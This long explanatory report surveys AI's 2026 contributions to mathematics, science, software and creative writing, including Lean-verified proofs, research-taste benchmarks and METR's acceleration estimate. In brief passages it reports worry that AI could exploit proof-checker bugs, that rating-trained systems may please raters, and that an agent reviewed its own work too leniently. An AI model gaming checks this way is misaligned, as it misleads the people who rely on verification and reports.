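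Will Sawin of Princeton put the gain at roughly 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. At that rate, the number of points must double about 70 times for the number of pairs per point to double. A limit that mathematicians proved in 1984 allows gains of up to about 26% per doubling, so the full answer to Erdős's question is still unknown.

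Nine mathematicians wrote a shorter and more general version of the proof, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). They say the novelty was in making the proof's sequence of number fields work in a search for counterexamples. The sequence itself was not new, and using number fields to look for counterexamples was not altogether new either. The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought the model's advantage was that it could pursue difficult lines of attack for longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

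This is an impressive case of what Boden calls combination, because the two ingredients came from distant parts of mathematics. It also comes close to something Wolf said would count as a breakthrough, a link between unrelated fields that opens a new area, though it is too early to say whether it will open one. Erdős posed the question, the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then worked with OpenAI's coding agent to make the text clearer.

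### New methods and disputed origins

Many of the October results also applied human ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite trick that replaces a geometric shape with a related object from another field. OpenAI's model had used it to solve two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

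The clearest sign so far of AI making a new tool, rather than finding a new use for an old one, is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's model. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is hopelessly slow in general. Proofs in this area usually write a solution in a long, redundant code that a tester can check by reading a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told her husband Scott Aaronson that the model had invented a completely new code through a strange recursive construction. Aaronson published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. These were her first impressions on the night of the release.

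Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is harder to assign, because people were already closing in on the problem. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress with Alpöge on the same family of problems. They were building on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof spread among mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the company denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

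### Faster algorithms

Some of the results are inventions in a more practical sense, because they are methods for computing something. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. For a signal with n samples, the standard method takes about n × log n steps, and nobody had beaten that since the 1960s. OpenAI's October algorithm reduces log n to log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a million samples, it would save less than one step out of about 20 million if nothing else changed.

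The earlier result mattered because it showed that the barrier could be broken. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the minimum number of steps, in the usual mathematical model of such calculations, is about n × √(log n). Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* that this proof had passed verification in Lean. For a million samples the formula gives about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, but it leaves out a constant factor that could wipe out the saving on any real computer. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

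On the same day OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan within a set of limits. For example, a bakery might need to decide how many loaves and cakes to make with the flour, butter and oven time it has. Efficient methods have existed for decades, but the guaranteed limit on how many steps they need depends on how many digits the quantities have, so weighing the flour more precisely can raise it. The new algorithm's limit does not depend on the number of digits. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided solid to another, and OpenAI disproved it in the same release.

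### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in such predictions never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for one million. The formal statement concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the primes. A zero is an input that makes the function equal zero, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from a known set called the trivial zeros.

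In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research. In October OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros in the outer parts of the region where they could lie. This limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹². Number theorists who studied the October proof found that it needed no new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who had helped to develop some of the techniques it uses, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

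The full proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. Testing for repeated zeros requires calculus, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for carrying functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which would be about a thousand links for studying the primes up to a million.

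In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes deciding to combine two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and finding the real setting that corresponded to it. From there, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, concluded in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone. That seems likely for this proof, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because OpenAI's model solved hundreds of lesser problems in a few hours each.

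#### What the checkers established

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thought was probably more than people had ever written in the language. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that their shared library stated the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiled, that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

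Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of them, explained why in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen any AI do this without being asked to.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) name three weaknesses in automated proof: specification, regress and utility. Specification concerns whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and regress concerns who checks the checker. The Riemann checks deal with both about as well as anyone could ask, partly because experts had vetted the statement long before. Many of the October results had not been vetted in this way, and four days after the release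 nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems.

Utility is harder to judge. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and say that an argument nobody can understand is not a proof at all. This dispute is as much about the word "proof" as about AI. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they will have to work to learn from it, as they did with the unit distance result.

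### Biology, medicine and materials

Chemists cannot verify a drug with software, as mathematicians can verify a proof with Lean. AI can predict far more molecules and materials than anyone can make, so each prediction should be judged by how far it has progressed from the computer to tests in the laboratory, in animals and in patients.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) listed 381,000 new crystals that GNoME, a DeepMind system, predicted would be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures by then, which supports the predictions but covers a tiny part of the list.

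Microsoft's MatterGen proposes materials with properties that a user asks for. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposals and measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt (2025) then argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that chemists had already described the compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data. The laboratory work had confirmed the compound's stiffness but not that it was new, which requires a separate check.

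Novelty is clearer in two cases from biology. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a known virus and made about 300 of the designs, 16 of which produced working viruses. A mixture of these killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, used AI to design possible antibiotics and made 24 of them. Seven worked selectively against bacteria, and two reduced infections in mice. These viruses and antibiotics are new and do what the researchers wanted, although people chose the goals, the starting points and the tests.

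The strongest evidence in patients concerns rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI software from Insilico Medicine identified the protein to target and helped design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the high-dose group had only 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The results justify a larger trial but do not yet prove that the drug works.

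AI can also propose explanations. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion, that the pieces use tails from different viruses, matched what Penadés's team had found in years of unpublished experiments. Much of the evidence was scattered across earlier papers, and the system combined it in a way nobody else had. It took the team's experiments to show that the suggestion was right.

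### Inventing programs and rewriting them

An AI's designs are cheaper to test in software than in other branches of engineering, because running a program costs very little. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which freed about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The system also found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first reduction in that number since 1969. In both cases people wrote the scoring rule and the system searched for programs that scored well.

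AI has also become good at finding flaws in existing software. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that most of the increase in security flaws disclosed by the cURL and OpenSSL projects in 2026 was credited to AI, compared with only a small share of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the number on record, so counting finds probably overstates their importance.

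The most striking feats by size are rewrites of existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. The rewrite came to about 535,000 lines. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of that work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

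This skilled work replaces labour that companies used to pay a lot for. People had already decided what the programs should do, so it isn't invention in the sense that matters for the first view. Engineers can also check the new version against the old one by giving both the same input and comparing the results.

### Why checkable problems came first

Automatic checking helps AI in two ways. During training, it supplies the reward that Silver and Sutton want, as the proof checker did for AlphaProof. After training, it lets a system make many failed attempts at a problem, because a computer can pick out a correct one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Without a checker, somebody would have to read 500 plausible arguments, of which about five are right.

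The research group Epoch AI has built *FrontierMath*, a set of open problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One problem is to find a table of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a table is extremely hard, but a laptop can check one in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

The cost of a test seems to matter more than whether it is automatic. The virus designers could make 300 genomes and accept a 95% failure rate. Nobody can run 300 clinical trials at that failure rate, so trials are a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense. Better drug designs will mostly reach patients only as fast as trials allow, until someone finds a cheaper test that doctors trust.

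Some fields, such as fiction and history, have no decisive test. Historians cannot rerun the events before the First World War to test what caused it. AI may still do very good work in these fields, because the skills it learns on checkable problems could carry over. But its mistakes would go uncorrected for longer, and a system that learns from people's ratings may learn to please the raters instead of being right. There is also no decisive test of which questions deserve an answer, even in mathematics, where a checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is important.

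## What people still do in AI-assisted research

A research project involves choosing a question, designing a test, carrying it out, checking the result and understanding it. AI agents are now good at designing and running experiments when given a question and a way to score the answers, but they are worse at choosing the question. People still do much of the checking that no program can do, and mathematicians disagree about whether AI could take over the work of understanding results.

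### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested AI models against the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. They scored the models' study designs separately from their choice of questions. Yang (2026), of the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. The models of early 2026 were much better at finding natural experiments, in which events happen to sort people into comparable groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time. On the choice of questions, no model from before 2026 won half of the comparisons. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder, and none of OpenAI's models won more than half.

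Snyder is one scholar in one field. Winning half the time is also a demanding standard, because published questions have already passed peer review. Fable 5.1's result suggests that choosing questions is not permanently out of AI's reach. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at choosing questions than some cheaper models, so the two skills do not seem to improve together.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields. They compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on the specific approaches. This comparison is a poor test of originality, because a good proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

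Two sets of figures from Anthropic suggest that AI models, compared with human researchers, are weaker at picking a project than at picking the next step within one. Its TASTE benchmark tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports results from real research sessions, in which Claude Opus 4.7's proposal for the next step beat the human researcher's in 50% of cases and a Claude Mythos model's did so in 60%.

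### Designing the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful measurement of AI's skill at experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip and five days in total.

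Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent and the same budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The score measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

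That trend is less dramatic than it sounds, because the multiplier measures only how much sooner a model reaches the expert's final result, not how far it surpasses it. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of computing time. By that measure, the models' performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

The tasks also come with a fixed question and a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts Claude competed with had seen their scores. But both models they tried lost about half or more of their efficiency, as you would expect if that efficiency depends partly on clear feedback.

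To see how original the AI's work was, the researchers had a model sort 540 final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published components, "modified" ones change a component, and "invented" ones contain something with no precedent in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

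The experts invented nothing either, so this doesn't show that originality stays human. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to come up with something fundamentally new. The experts' one clear advantage was judging whether a result meant anything. The best of them measured how much scores varied by chance from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

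### Projects from start to finish

AI has done worse on tests that call for a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment based on a technique from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. AI agents that had never seen the paper had to find their own way to improve training as much. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

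Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and colleagues tried what they call shadow evaluation, according to a *Nature* news story that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) reprinted. They gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research problems from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. The problems were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The papers' original authors graded the AI's work 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 on the other.

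The system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, wrote a reasonable literature review and caught its own fabrications, but it showed poor judgment. It settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also narrowed its conclusions until they meant little, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Two projects are a tiny sample, and authors may judge a rival attempt at their own problem harshly. Other researchers told *Nature* that a stricter set-up would fix some of its faults.

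*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents worked in 35 laboratories for twelve weeks. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded their own journal. Most of the studies were about small language models, so anyone could check a result by running code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, often within hours. Times Higher Education reported that the research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and that the agents still needed guidance (*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 2026).

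### Running and checking the work

Agents now carry out most steps in computer-based research, and sometimes in laboratory research too. *No. 033* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) summarises work on AutoDNA, a system that runs DNA experiments of more than 11,000 steps on over 20 types of instrument. People only restock the chemicals. AutoDNA matched experts' yields and finished 3.2 times faster because it ran steps in parallel.

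A study involves many small choices, and agents do not make them consistently. Torres also reports that when 30 agents tried to replicate one study of gene activity in bacteria, they produced 18 incompatible ways of analysing the data. Somebody has to decide which of the 18 is right, or whether the original finding depends on the choice.

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes a routine for this kind of checking in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. The models' objections save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as proof, because different models' errors are not independent. If two models each missed a given flaw 10% of the time, both would miss it 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the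 time if they always missed the same flaws.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI companies have gone furthest in using AI for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect at one of them in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

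Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

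Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

The estimate covers the whole company, where people still set the direction, so it does not measure how much AI could do alone. But it is relevant to the weak-link argument, which Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied to coding in a LessWrong post. He argued that the rest of a researcher's work limits how much research gains from faster coding. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year. That is some evidence that AI is also speeding up the rest of the work, or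 soon will.

### Understanding the result

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on the blog of one of them, Terence Tao. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that the race to do so harms mathematics. Famous problems were useful because solving one required new insight. Other mathematicians would then study the solution, simplify it and eventually put it in a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If a company releases solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solved problem is no longer a sign of understanding, and young mathematicians lose the problems they used to train on.

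They also object that hurried announcements leave out earlier work that the solutions build on. They think AI could speed up real understanding, and they are not against it as such. More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

What followed OpenAI's results partly supports the medallists' account. Nine mathematicians made the unit distance proof shorter and more general, which is the process the medallists describe. Hundreds of results then arrived at once in October. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that mathematicians set up a shared online project to correct the write-ups, many of which had unclear proofs and missing citations.

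Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding has never meant just one thing. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and took decades. No single mathematician can fully absorb the proof, yet mathematicians accept and use the theorem. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI's proofs in the same way.

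AI may do the explaining as well. Idrissi already asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, and Dana Moshkovitz needed AI's help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. There is no strong reason to think that explaining a proof clearly is harder for AI than finding one. If models learn to do it well, the medallists' complaint about unreadable results would be much weaker, and mathematicians would have much less hope of making a living as interpreters.

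But someone still has to follow an explanation. Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, has said that human understanding is the goal of mathematical research, according to Leiden University (2026). If that is the goal, a machine cannot achieve it for people. András Juhász of Oxford takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

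In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to interpret AI's results, repair and formalise the existing literature, and find new ways to explain it. They would base hiring on talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers, since a paper no longer proves that its author can do the work. Some of these tasks look no safer from automation than proving theorems. For example, OpenAI's model already supplied formal Lean proofs for 42% of its October results.

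### Credit and disclosure

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). The rule leaves open whom to name when a model did most of the thinking. OpenAI named only itself as author on its unit distance paper. Sébastien Bubeck said the result belonged to the whole company and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof.

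The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves authorship for people. Several mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI that generates a valid proof can deserve the credit. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris defends the clause as a political statement and does not claim that it follows from the concept of an author. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by November Anthropic was listing Claude as the author of papers, while OpenAI signed its papers as a company.

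Quanta also reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI. The real share is probably higher, because authors mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose it. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) describes how Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University looked for AI statements in every new paper in two branches of mathematics during one week in September. He also contacted some authors to remind them of their responsibility to report their methods.

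Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. The essay includes such a disclosure, which states that Kretschmer used a model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, but wrote all of the text without it.

### Output across the sciences

Mathematics is a small field, and larger studies have looked at how AI affects science in general. The best known is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature*, the source of the earlier figures of three times as many papers on a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The study used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences relied on AI. Scientists who used AI also received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not and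 became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar topics lie close together, then compared how much of that space papers with and without AI covered. Later papers that built on the same AI study also engaged with one another 22% less than those that built on the same study without AI. The researchers' explanation is that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data. Most of the papers they examined predate today's agents and used AI as a tool for analysis, so the narrowing may not apply to agents that can gather their own data.

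Ambitious and well-funded researchers may be the first to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference does not isolate the effect of AI on a given scientist. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring that effect in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, published in *Science*. They analysed about 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024, estimated from the wording when each author started writing with a language model, and compared the author's output before and after. Output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, probably because writing in English had taken them more time.

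They also found that more complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers, so reviewers can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of good research. Their findings on breadth differ from Hao's, since people who searched with an AI tool found newer and less-cited work. Both results can be true, because a scientist can read more widely and still work on the same topics as everyone else.

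### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, the most striking evidence on how AI changes scientists' work was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, team by team in random order. The random order made the study persuasive because it would rule out the possibility that better scientists had adopted AI first. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it publicly.

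Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about the paper to MIT. In May 2025 the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and the journal considering it. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

Every empirical claim in the paper fell with the data:

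- Scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and product prototypes rose by 17%.
- The output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging the AI's suggestions.
- AI took over 57% of the work of generating ideas, and scientists spent the time on evaluating candidates instead.
- 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work, mainly because it was less creative and used less of their skill.

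People still repeat the second and third claims as the idea that AI will generate and people will judge. That may turn out to be true, and the experts in TasteVal did judge results better than the models. But the field experiment at this company is no longer evidence that good judgment made scientists more productive with AI, and the 44% figure has no reliable data behind it.

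## AI writing, images and music judged blind

No program can tell whether a poem is good, so researchers mostly compare AI's writing, pictures and music with people's by asking people to judge them. They hide who made each work, because many people rate the same poem lower when they think AI wrote it. The results depend on the AI, the judges, which human works the researchers picked and how long the works are.

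### Poems and short prose

The best-known blind test of poetry is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which mixed poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets and collected 16,340 guesses about which were which. Only 46.6% were right, slightly below chance, because people judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than the real poets' poems. Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, points out that people who score below chance probably do notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The difference in this test was slight, since reversing every guess would have made only 53.4% of them right.

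In a second experiment, 696 other people rated the poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality, according to Nature Asia. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems liked ChatGPT's more. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems simpler and easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Both sides could be right, because banal poems can be easy to understand.

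In a later experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading university creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task from a prompt that included examples. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages in pairs without knowing which were written by AI.

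The table gives odds ratios. Above 1, readers favoured the AI passage, and below 1 they favoured the human one.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted AI, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

Before fine-tuning, trained readers strongly disliked the AI's writing, while general readers preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, general readers by a wider margin. Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing habits that mark prose as AI-written. Leading detection programs flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning passages into a publishable book.

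Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and sentence structure. The writers chose the human passage over the prompted AI's in 82.7% of comparisons, but they chose the fine-tuned AI's passage over the human one 62% of the time. When the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

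This experiment is the strongest evidence that AI can match skilled writers, but the task suited the AI and tested craft much more than originality. The writers had to imitate another author's voice in a few hundred words, which novelists don't usually try to do. The fine-tuned model had been trained on everything that author had published, so it depended on the author having written those books first.

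Earlier studies listed in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) show a similar split between kinds of reader. Average readers preferred AI writing even to the work of canonical poets, while literary experts consistently preferred professional writers. The paper also found that one group of readers, most of them not experts, cared most about features such as readability and varied vocabulary.

In March 2026 the *New York Times* ran a quiz that set five passages by Claude Opus 4.5 against five by famous authors. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine*. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that readers divided almost evenly in the pairs with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Elizabeth Bishop. They preferred Hilary Mantel to Claude by 56% to 44%, and Claude to the astronomer Carl Sagan by 65% to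 35%. Without the Sagan pair, the human authors would have had a small lead.

Claude wrote its passages after seeing the human ones, so it did not have to come up with a subject. Some quiz takers must also have recognised passages from famous books, which would mean they were not judging blind.

The LessWrong post argues that the quiz takers missed real differences in skill. In Mantel's passage, each sentence gives a reason for the one before it. A man should conceal his past because uncertainty gives him power, and it gives him power because other people fill the gap with their fears. Claude's version makes a series of claims about ambiguity that don't support one another. A reader replied that Claude's passage was very good because it hid several meanings in a text about hidden meanings. The post's writer preferred the human passage in all five pairs, but four friends who took the quiz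 each chose at least one of Claude's.

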